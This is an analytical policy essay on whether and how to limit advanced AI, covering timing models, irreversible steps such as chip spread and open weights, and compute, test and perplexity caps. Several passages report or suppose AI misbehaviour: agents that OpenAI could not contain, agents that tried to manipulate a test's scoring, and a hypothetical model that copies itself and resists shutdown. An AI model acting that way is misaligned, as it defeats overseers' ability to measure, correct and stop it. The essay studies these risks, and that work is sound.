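Setting the value of never building at 0 implies that nothing bad happens in a world without superintelligence. The philosopher Bostrom (2026) rejects that baseline in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. He compares the choice to that of a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, who may gain from waiting for a better surgeon but could die in the meantime.

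In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone's mortality rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the probability that it kills everyone is below 97%. The limit is this high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

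Bostrom then lets the risk fall over time as safety research advances. The best delay is usually a few years at most, and it is shortest when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. Fast progress soon makes building safe enough, while slow progress means that waiting reduces the risk very little. In this model, never building is best only when the risk is extremely high and hardly falls. Bostrom counts only people alive today and leaves for later work the view that future generations matter equally. The choice between these views is a moral one. On the second view, losing a decade to delay matters little compared with losing the whole future.

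The case for a permanent ban in the worked example is also weaker if abstaining causes a loss. If never building is worth −50 instead of 0, and the bad case still has probability 0.2, waiting and learning is worth 72 − 10 = 62, because the decision-maker still abstains in the bad case and takes the loss. The probability of failure at which a permanent ban becomes better rises from 0.36 to about 0.59.

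Waiting can also be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the hazard of advancing to a stronger model from the hazard of operating existing models. A pause stops the first hazard while it lasts, but the second continues every month. But safety research during the pause can make later models safer, which is a separate benefit from learning how dangerous they are. In the first example, a pause would still be worthwhile if the decision-maker learned nothing but the probability of the bad case fell from 5% to 4% as a result of the pause.

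Gan works through a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group suggests a 75% chance of catastrophe if a developer takes 18 months to go from fully automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts. To keep the monthly risk under a ceiling of roughly 1%, safety research would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months with every chip devoted to safety, so the total is about 17 months. A rival close behind limits total development time to 30 months. A government could promise to respect both the ceiling and the deadline only if safety research were at least 57% as productive as assumed, and nobody has measured that productivity. Gan acknowledges that the inputs are guesses, but whatever their values, a government has to set the length of a pause before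 it knows how much the pause will achieve.

### Precaution against irreversible harm

A version of this argument appears in law as part of the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), provides that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Sunstein finds weak versions like this sensible, but they offer little guidance on how much a government should spend on precaution.

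In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) uses option value to sharpen the principle. His Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle holds that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later. In the first worked example, building now is worth 45 and waiting with learning is worth 85.5, so a regulator should be willing to pay up to 40.5 for the power to hold the system back until the facts are known. For AI, that might mean paying for inspectors and for the legal authority to halt a training run.

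This principle supports a temporary limit better than a permanent one. A regulator who makes sacrifices to keep the power to stop a system later can still either allow the system or stop it, while a truly permanent ban removes the option to allow it. Supporters of a permanent ban therefore need a further argument, either that temporary limits fail too often or that the harm is of a kind nobody should risk.

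The latter argument uses "irreversible" in a different sense. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, argues that the concept is poorly defined, since the passage of time makes every loss irreversible in some sense. For example, if medical research is delayed by a year, neither that year nor the patients who died during it can be recovered. He distinguishes the value of staying flexible from the idea that some losses are distinctive or even unique, so that nothing could make up for them. Someone who regards the end of human control over the future as a unique loss is saying that −1,000 is the wrong value for it, or that no number can represent it.

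### Where the calculation breaks down

The examples use exact probabilities, which nobody has for superintelligence. This matters less than one might expect for the choice between waiting and building now. If the limit is sure to hold and the information will arrive, waiting is better whenever the probability of the bad case is above about 1%, so people who put it at 5% and at 50% can support the same pause. They disagree about a permanent ban, because any failure probability is tolerable at the 5% estimate, but only one up to 0.09 is tolerable at 50%. Neither group can observe q in advance.

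One response to unknown probabilities is to plan for the worst case. Sunstein, in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), defends precautions of this kind, partly because people underrate catastrophic losses and partly because politicians put off measures that impose burdens now and bring benefits much later. As a strict rule, planning for the worst case favours a ban that cannot fail over a temporary limit that might, however small q is, because it ignores the good outcome. It also gives no clear guidance to someone who thinks, as Bostrom does, that a world without superintelligence is exposed to catastrophe too.

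Very large losses cause a related difficulty. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who can give up consumption to remove a risk of human extinction. Even when the paper caps that risk at a value meant to be almost negligible, the planner would sacrifice a substantial share of consumption, especially if the planner cares a lot about the distant future. If the loss is infinite, any option with the slightest chance of catastrophe is worth minus infinity, including a permanent ban that might fail, so the calculation can no longer rank a careful policy above a reckless one. Infinite benefits can cause the same problem. Bostrom sets aside more exotic possibilities partly because they might make expected lifespan infinite with or without superintelligence. If the loss is finite, even if it is huge, people can still argue about q.

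The most practical difficulty is that information may not arrive by itself. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information comes with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Some knowledge about AI does come without building new systems, such as advances in the mathematics of safety or in methods for examining existing models. But OpenAI was running its agents when it learned in July 2026 that it could not contain them, and it learned this because it was running them. If building is the only way to learn the truth, waiting in the first example is worth 35.5 and building now is worth 45, so the option-value argument for delay no longer holds.

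There may still be a case for building something smaller. Suppose the bad case has a probability of 0.2, and a limited trial would reveal the truth with no drawback in the good case except delay. If a bad system does 100 of damage during the trial, the trial is worth 72 − 20 = 52, which is better than a ban. The trial remains better until the damage in the bad case reaches 360. Above that, it risks too much of the harm it is meant to test for, and a ban is better.

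In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator who learns both from scaling up a technology and from letting time pass, while a company that may know more, and may care less about harm, chooses how fast to go. The best rule they find is a cap on how far the company can scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. This rule gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company knows or wants, within the range the model allows. A company that goes slower than the cap does so to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives, and this never leaves the regulator worse off. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), combined a fixed tax on risky research with a hard limit on experimentation. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman likewise find that gradual adoption is best, and that a faster-improving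 technology can call for slower adoption if its potential damage grows with its productivity.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap is also the only time-consistent rule among those that give this guarantee, so the regulator would still choose it at every later stage and has no need to bind itself. This is probably the best theoretical support for the kind of evolving limits OpenAI proposes. But the model has only one company, and its regulator can enforce the cap perfectly and has goals that never drift from society's. In the model, the regulator can also stop at any level, so scaling up a little never commits anyone to scaling up further. If one step leads to a system that can improve and spread without its developer, the regulator needs to identify that step before allowing it.

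## Which steps in AI development cannot be taken back

A government that decides in 2030 to halt the development of more capable AI will have to find the chips used to develop it, control how people use them and persuade other governments to do the same. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists 15 developments that could make this impossible before then, and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers want an international halt, and he judges each development by the damage it would do to a treaty that he and his colleagues designed. He acknowledges that his analysis matters less to governments that would settle for weaker assurance, for example by making companies liable for harm.

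*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a treaty that would forbid the largest training runs, move big clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict some research. People could keep using existing models. The treaty concentrates on training because a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it, so once a dangerous model exists, a government has to watch small clusters as well as large ones. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm itself, substantially help people build a model that could, or do either after modification.

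### Chips that governments cannot find

Chips spread through illegal and legal sales. Smugglers may leave no records for investigators, and a lawful buyer may be in a country that later refuses inspections. Governments that expect a ban may also stockpile chips in secret. Scher and colleagues point out that the risk comes from the absolute number of untracked chips. A hidden cluster big enough to train a dangerous model is a problem even if it holds a tiny share of the world's chips. An honest government also has to convince its rivals that it has no such cluster, which may mean letting them into military sites.

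There is some evidence of this spread. Barnett notes that the US charged a technology company's co-founder in March 2026 with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, and that in May the US government cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten Chinese firms. The total stock of AI chips is also growing fast. Epoch AI, an organisation that measures trends in AI, reports in its list of findings, *Our latest work*, that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026, around 65% more than in the previous quarter. Still, a few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power.

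Barnett rates the spread of chips as difficult to reverse but writes that it might become effectively irreversible. "Difficult" seems right for now, because chips are physical objects that need power and cooling, and a state that knows where they are can seize them or buy them back.

The easiest precaution is probably to keep chip production concentrated. Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers, so export controls on manufacturing equipment can limit the number of places to watch. Barnett also wants governments to trace existing stockpiles, fund ways of telling what a chip is doing, and require new chips to prove their location in order to work. Small customers would mostly rent computing power from cloud companies instead of buying chips. This may have a bigger downside than it appears to, because it gives a few companies more control over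 who can use AI. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports building the ability to restrain AI but counts concentrated power among its main dangers.

### Methods that make training cheaper

When researchers publish a better training method, other developers can use it to reach the same capability with less compute and smaller clusters. Any fixed compute threshold then has to come down, and inspectors have more sites to watch. If this continued until one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, chip controls would no longer work. Barnett rates the spread of better methods as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can withdraw a method that thousands of people have read.

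How soon this could happen depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, which researchers have not established. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16- to 60-fold annual reductions in recent models and forecasts a 20-fold reduction for the following year. The MIRI paper measures how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after someone has first reached it, which is the relevant rate for a government trying to keep a known capability out of reach. At the low end, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates a 1.6-fold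 annual reduction from algorithms alone, holding data and model size fixed.

Scher and colleagues would let people keep the equivalent of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites, a cluster that cost about $500,000 in 2025. For each rate, the last column below shows when a training run that now needs 100,000 chips could be done on 16 in the same amount of time, if that rate continues.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in training compute | Years until 16 chips are enough |
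|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | About 3× (90% range 1.5–64×) | 8 (2–23) |
| Epoch AI | 10× (80% range 2–50×) | 4 (2–13) |
| MIRI | 20× (80% range 2–200×) | 3 (2–13) |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6×, algorithms only | 19 |

These extrapolations may be too pessimistic, because some methods help large training runs far more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues) could explain less than a 100-fold gain in training efficiency at small scales, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. But its experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, whereas 16 H100s could perform something like 10²³ in a year. The results don't show how much a cluster of that size would benefit.

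Epoch AI also suspects that better data accounts for most of the progress. An expensive data set is harder to pass on than an idea in a paper. However, developers can overcome this through distillation, training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Anyone who makes a strong model available may therefore be making the next one cheaper for others to build.

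Researchers are also learning to spread a single training run over many small sites, which could keep each site below the size that inspectors monitor. Barnett cites a project that trained a 72-billion-weight model over the internet with participants who did not have to trust each other. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or looking for suspicious data traffic, but a competent adversary might disguise the traffic. Asking leading companies to stop publishing research on this technique would be a first step with fairly few drawbacks, since people who only use existing models don't need the technique.

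### Released, stolen and undeletable weights

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest irreversible step. People download copies, remove the safeguards and run the model on their own machines. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer that keeps the weights can do all of these. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

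Open weights give users privacy and safety researchers access, but they also put a rough limit on how long a developer can keep any capability under its control. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a gap that had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months in October. Across all abilities, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January. The true gap may be wider, since *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged June's leading open model, GLM-5.2, significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. If these gaps persist, a government has perhaps four to eight months between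 the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its permanent release.

Its successor, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 each, Epoch AI reported on 29 October. Banning the model now would not remove the copies that people already have. Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes roughly a threefold yearly gain in efficiency to better algorithms.

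Governments and companies can still limit future releases of open models quickly if they want to. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba published its latest flagship model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber skills of their models. The Chinese government had proposed export controls in October on advanced AI technologies, including models that rank among the world's top ten, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in the meantime, though it is less clear what counts as exporting a model. Governments and companies can limit releases more easily if they know what a model can do before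 its release, which is why Barnett recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities and incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly inspectors inside AI companies.

Keeping the weights private only partly solves the problem. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training leaves copies on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. A spy or the developer could take a copy. Even if a developer deleted every copy, it would have no reliable way to prove this to a rival government. Barnett therefore considers training a catastrophically dangerous model to be the irreversible step, even before any release or theft.

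He also considers a dangerous model that could copy itself to new servers, obtain computing power and resist shutdown. The countermeasures he cites from a RAND report include high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and an attempt to shut down the global internet. Even these might fail, because some data centres have shielding.

### Dependence on AI

Economic dependence repeats the flood-plain problem, since businesses and investors plan and invest on the expectation that AI will keep improving. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. People also become attached to AI companions, and AI companies lobby against restraint.

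Barnett rates this dependence as difficult to reverse, but much of it could continue under a limit on new systems. A hospital that relies on today's models could keep using them if the law only stopped developers from training stronger ones. Investors who had counted on stronger models would lose money, perhaps a great deal, but a government could compensate them if necessary. Making clear now that future limits would spare existing models would reduce opposition, with almost no downside. A limit is harder to impose if a catastrophically dangerous model is already in general use, because the government would have to take away something people depend on.

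Military dependence is harder to unwind, since neither side wants to disarm first. Barnett expects that a war between the United States and China would end any negotiation over AI and give both a stronger motive to build it. For now, a workable agreement could start with these two countries, though more will have to agree if more reach the frontier. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years. Barnett suggests that the two governments begin by exchanging information about the locations of major data centres and the progress of their AI systems. The United States and the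 Soviet Union accepted far more intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

### The argument for limiting research

Scher and colleagues think a halt to AI development would fail without restrictions on research, though they concede that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. If governments limited only computing power, models would still improve through better algorithms. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters each year and eventually home computers, which might be impossible and which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable. Sudden discoveries are a further danger because they give little warning. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, roughly as much as two years of ordinary progress. An alternative to today's methods might need far less computing power still. A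 government could close data centres after such a discovery, but people would still know how the method works.

*Why a research ban?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that no law can stop scientists from thinking in private. It claims that making publication illegal would deter perhaps 99.9% of people, and that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest. Nobody has measured that figure, and even 0.1% could be too many if they shared a method that was cheap to use. Scher and colleagues, who are more specific about enforcement, estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

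The small number of experts also supports an objection to the ban. Published methods aren't enough to train a large model, because engineers learn much of their craft by working on large training runs, including how to spot and rescue a failing run. If a halt broke up these teams for 20 years, much of that tacit knowledge would disappear, and anyone who broke the rules would have to relearn it by trial and error. The objection has some force, but skills may survive better in AI than in most technologies. People can copy code and weights exactly, and models that already write software could supply some of the missing expertise. The loss of tacit knowledge would probably delay a violator but not stop one.

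A better objection is that large-scale training remains visible. Epoch AI was able to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. As long as dangerous systems need sites like these, governments can control the sites and leave researchers free to publish. This may not last, since more efficient methods and distributed training make large sites less necessary. A government that wants to avoid a research ban might be able to rely on site controls for most of a decade if efficiency triples each year, but for three years if it grows twentyfold each year. Much of the disagreement over a research ban could therefore be about how fast efficiency will grow, which nobody knows.

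### Impossible limits and costlier ones

An irreversible step does not always rule out later limits. Nobody can recall GLM-5.3, for example, but governments can still forbid developers to train something stronger. Most of these steps make later limits harder to impose at first, and would make them impossible only under further conditions.

| Step | Immediate effect on later limits | When limits could become impossible |
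|---|---|---|
| Chips spread to unknown places | Governments need more searches and inspections | Hidden chips are enough to train a dangerous model |
| Researchers publish cheaper training methods | Inspectors must monitor smaller clusters | Consumer hardware is enough to train a dangerous model |
| A developer trains a dangerous model and keeps it private | Governments must monitor use as well as training | Someone copies the weights and runs them on unmonitored chips |
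| Someone publishes or steals a dangerous model's weights | Governments can no longer reliably prevent its use | For later models, when this one can do AI research on a small cluster |
| The economy comes to depend on AI | A halt costs more money and political support | No technical point; a major power may refuse to pay the price |

A model that could do AI research on a few chips would probably do the most damage. It could find better training methods without a large data centre or any human researchers, so interviews and inspections would miss much of its work. Barnett therefore wants governments to be ready to stop development before such a model exists, and it may exist well before superintelligence does.

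### Recognising a point of no return

Governments may not know when they are close to losing control. Barnett points out that nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many, predict before training what a model will be able to do, or tell whether a system could start dangerous AI development by itself. Benchmarks miss important abilities, and their results are hard to translate into a level of risk. Governments might discover the threshold only after crossing it, so he advises them to act early instead of waiting for clearer signs.

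This argument doesn't show how early they should act. It would have applied just as well five years ago, and it can't rule out that the point has already passed. *Radical Optionality* describes the opposite risk, that governments with too little information will stifle innovation or lock in badly designed rules. But it also notes that institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits for certainty may then be unable to act. These points favour building the capacity to stop AI development over stopping it immediately.

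Barnett's five recommendations fit that conclusion: tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, tracking AI capabilities and pursuing diplomacy. None would halt development, and governments could drop most of them fairly easily if the danger turned out to be smaller than he fears. But they would do little to slow the publication of better training methods, so even a government that followed all five would have less time left each year before controlling large data centres stopped being enough.

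## How a capability limit is defined, measured and revised

A developer planning a training run needs to know whether the finished model will be legal, and a bare ban on superintelligence doesn't settle that. The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the advocacy nonprofit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, describes superintelligence as AI that would far outperform every human at practically every mental task. Nobody can check a system against that description until it exists, and by then the ban has failed. The Sanders–Casar bill has the same problem, regardless of its wording. Legislators need a proxy that inspectors can measure early and that rises roughly with the ability legislators fear.

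The main candidates for measuring a capability limit are training compute, the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. All three can mislead, and developers can game them.

### Training compute and Aguirre's caps

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has made the most detailed case for limiting compute. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024) calls for an indefinite hard limit on the computation used to train any one neural network (the kind of mathematical function behind today's AI models) and a limit on how fast such a network may run.

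He starts from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. He judges that it had reached the level of typical people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, so 10²⁵ FLOP may mark the boundary between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them. He also notes that a human brain is estimated to perform up to 10¹⁶ operations per second, which comes to about 10²⁵ operations over 30 years, but the brain estimates are too rough for this match to be much of an argument.

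Aguirre doesn't claim to know where the danger begins, and writes that it could be with the next generation of models or the one after. He wants to stop early because competition will be harder to interrupt later, and because once a system exists, people will be pressed to use it and tempted to steal it. He also expects people to get nearly all the benefits they want from AI below the limit. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed only about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. If some benefit requires superhuman AI, people can still build that AI later, when they know how to do so safely. This is the option-value argument again, so Bostrom's objection about the people who die in the meantime applies here too.

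*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's later book-length essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes specific caps. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches human experts at most tasks.) Developers would report every model above 10²⁵ FLOP of total compute or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in operation. Governments would forbid models above 10²⁷ FLOP of total compute or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation. The training cap is about 50 times the compute used to train GPT-4. If 16 H100 chips perform about 10²³ FLOP in a year, a developer would need 160,000 of them for a year to reach it.

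The cap on speed exists because people can't supervise something that works far faster than they do. Aguirre compares the supervisor to a chief executive whose staff all work at 100 times her speed. By his own figures, however, the cap of 10²⁰ operations per second looks too high to prevent this. GPT-4 used about 560 trillion operations for each token (a word or part of a word), and roughly seven tokens per second match the speed of human thought. At the cap, such a model could run about 25,000 times faster than human thought. A larger model needs more operations per token, but probably not enough to slow it to a speed people could supervise.

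Compute has the great advantage that outsiders can count it. It takes place on scarce hardware from very few manufacturers, and Keep the Future Human describes chips that could produce cryptographic proof of how much computation went into a model. A developer could still try to get around a cap in several ways:

- It could do the arithmetic at lower precision. Hardware performance varies by a factor of ten or more with precision, so Aguirre suggests counting everything in standard 16-bit operations.
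- It could begin with an existing model, or train a new one on an existing model's outputs, and count only the new work. The proposed cap covers the total compute behind a model's output, which should close this loophole if inspectors can trace the model's ancestry.
- It could leave the training run alone and improve the model afterwards, for example by connecting it to better tools.

### How a fixed number drifts

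Even if every developer obeys a cap written in FLOP, the cap permits more capable models each year as training methods become more efficient.

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a compute cap of C allows an ability that once took C × rᵗ. Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP and r is 3, close to the historical estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. After five years, the cap allows an ability that once took 3⁵, or 243, times as much compute, about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If r is 6, which lies between that estimate and Epoch AI's figure of 10, the multiplier is 7,776 and the result is about 7.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

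| Yearly fall in the compute needed | What a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP allows after five years, in today's terms | Cap needed by then to hold ability level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 9.5 × 10²³ |
| 3× | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 4.1 × 10²² |
| 6× | 7.8 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 × 10²¹ |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10³⁰ | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |

A limit fixed in FLOP allows increasingly capable systems over time, without anyone having to revise the limit or show that safeguards have improved.

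Governments could lower the compute cap to compensate, but they would soon have to regulate small clusters. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, then after five years a cap that still held capability at the original level would be low enough for 16 H100s to exceed in about five months. If it falls sixfold each year, they could exceed the cap in about five days. These figures may exaggerate the problem, since some efficiency gains seem to help large training runs much more than small ones.

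Legislators could also write the reduction into the law, so that the cap falls threefold every year without a new vote. This would rely on a rate that researchers haven't agreed on. If the true rate were sixfold, the cap would be 32 times too high after five years. If it were 1.6-fold, the cap would be about 23 times too low. But without some kind of schedule, developers would only have to wait for the limit to weaken, while people who want to maintain it would have to win a vote to lower the cap every year or two.

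Keep the Future Human concedes most of this. As hardware gets faster, the caps will apply to smaller and smaller clusters, perhaps even single chips, and better algorithms may require lower caps or make compute largely irrelevant. Governments would then have to regulate by risk or capability instead. The essay presents the caps as a way to gain time, and its figures for this hard limit are only starting values, "adjustable as appropriate".

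### Tests for dangerous abilities

The obvious alternative is to measure the ability itself. Testers give a model a task, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and count how often it succeeds. The result doesn't change when training gets cheaper, and it measures what regulators care about. In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O’Shei (2026) calls for checkpoints of this kind, which would test whether a model completes tasks, stays within the access it has and behaves safely in an isolated environment.

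Testers need a model to test. If training a catastrophically dangerous model is already the irreversible step, as Barnett argues, testing it after training is too late. Developers can test saved versions during training, but abilities sometimes appear with little warning.

Passing a test shows that a model can do something, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt. The chance that it fails all 20 attempts in a test is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, and testers may then record that it lacks the ability. If 700 copies, about as many as joined the attack on Hugging Face, then try once each, around seven can be expected to succeed. Users also find better prompts and tools after a release, so the same weights may fail a test this year and pass it next year.

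Companies normally want high benchmark scores to show customers, but a company that would have to stop at a certain score has reason to want a low one. It might give the model little time or few tools, or train it to refuse the test tasks without removing the underlying ability. Outside testers could prevent some of this if they had access to a version without safeguards, but the model's own behaviour could still distort the results. The agents in the Hugging Face episode had, in METR's view, tried to manipulate a test's scoring, and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of when people are testing or training them, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

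### Perplexity

Pachocki argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Pachocki therefore prefers to start from the quality of those predictions, which developers already measure during pretraining, and considers it the best single guide to how AI is advancing.

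A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token, given the text before it)

N is the number of tokens in the test text. If a model gives four successive correct tokens the probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, their negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69, 1.61 and 0.51, and the average is 0.73. A lower average is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0. Perplexity is e raised to this average, here about 2.1, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

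Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, which it keeps out of the training data. The table gives the scores OpenAI released. The middle column converts them into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual in this field.

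| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further major abilities, which Pachocki cannot name |

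Pachocki reports that mathematical results began arriving one after another once OpenAI moved to the model at 0.76, and he thinks research on AI could change as suddenly. His range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, and Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) rightly warns readers not to mistake it for his proposed limit.

A perplexity limit avoids the worst problem with compute limits, which is that they become more permissive as training methods improve. If researchers find a method that needs a third of the computation, developers can train a more capable model under the same FLOP cap, but a perplexity limit doesn't loosen because the model's better predictions show up in its score. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, called perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason. Developers can also monitor the score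 during pretraining and stop a run before it passes the limit, and they don't have to guess in advance which dangerous ability to test for.

Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki himself listing four weaknesses. They are more serious for a legal limit than for a company tracking its own progress.

Scores from different companies are hard to compare because developers use different test texts, training data and ways of dividing text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well, with a total loss of 200, but one divides the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens gives both models the same score, about 0.29 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, suggests that companies may have to report bits per byte. His team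 could publish a directly comparable log-perplexity, 0.819 for its model MAI-2 Base, only because OpenAI let it use the test text and both companies tokenize text in the same way. This arrangement would be hard to extend to every rival. If the text became public, developers could train on it, and if one company kept it, the others would have to trust that company or hand over their models.

Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. O'Shei adds that it can't show what an agent will do with real access to other software. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind also say that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. Pachocki answers that advances in perplexity lead to new abilities, even if nobody can tell which. That may well be true, but the evidence comes from one company's models in a period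 when nearly everything about them was improving. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematical results but doubts that it shows the lower score caused them.

The score also doesn't measure progress made after pretraining, which is probably the most damaging of its four problems. Chain-of-thought reasoning made models far more capable without changing their perplexity. thezvi observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, so most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from outside pretraining. A perplexity limit set in 2023 slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, which makes the score more informative now than it was in 2024, but the next large advance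 may not come from pretraining.

Finally, some of any text is unpredictable, so perplexity has a floor, but nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger leaps in intelligence. A framework that let developers advance by 0.05 at a time would then allow a bigger leap at each stage, so perplexity limits can drift too.

A developer could exploit these weaknesses fairly easily. It might leave relevant code out of the training data, which would worsen the model's score on OpenAI's test without harming its other abilities as much. Or it might stop pretraining just short of the limit and spend the rest of its budget on later training. Pachocki proposes limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and the other measurements seem indispensable. An inspector could use perplexity to decide when to look more closely,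 but would still need tests of the model's abilities and behaviour to decide what it may do or whether training may continue.

### OpenAI's proposal

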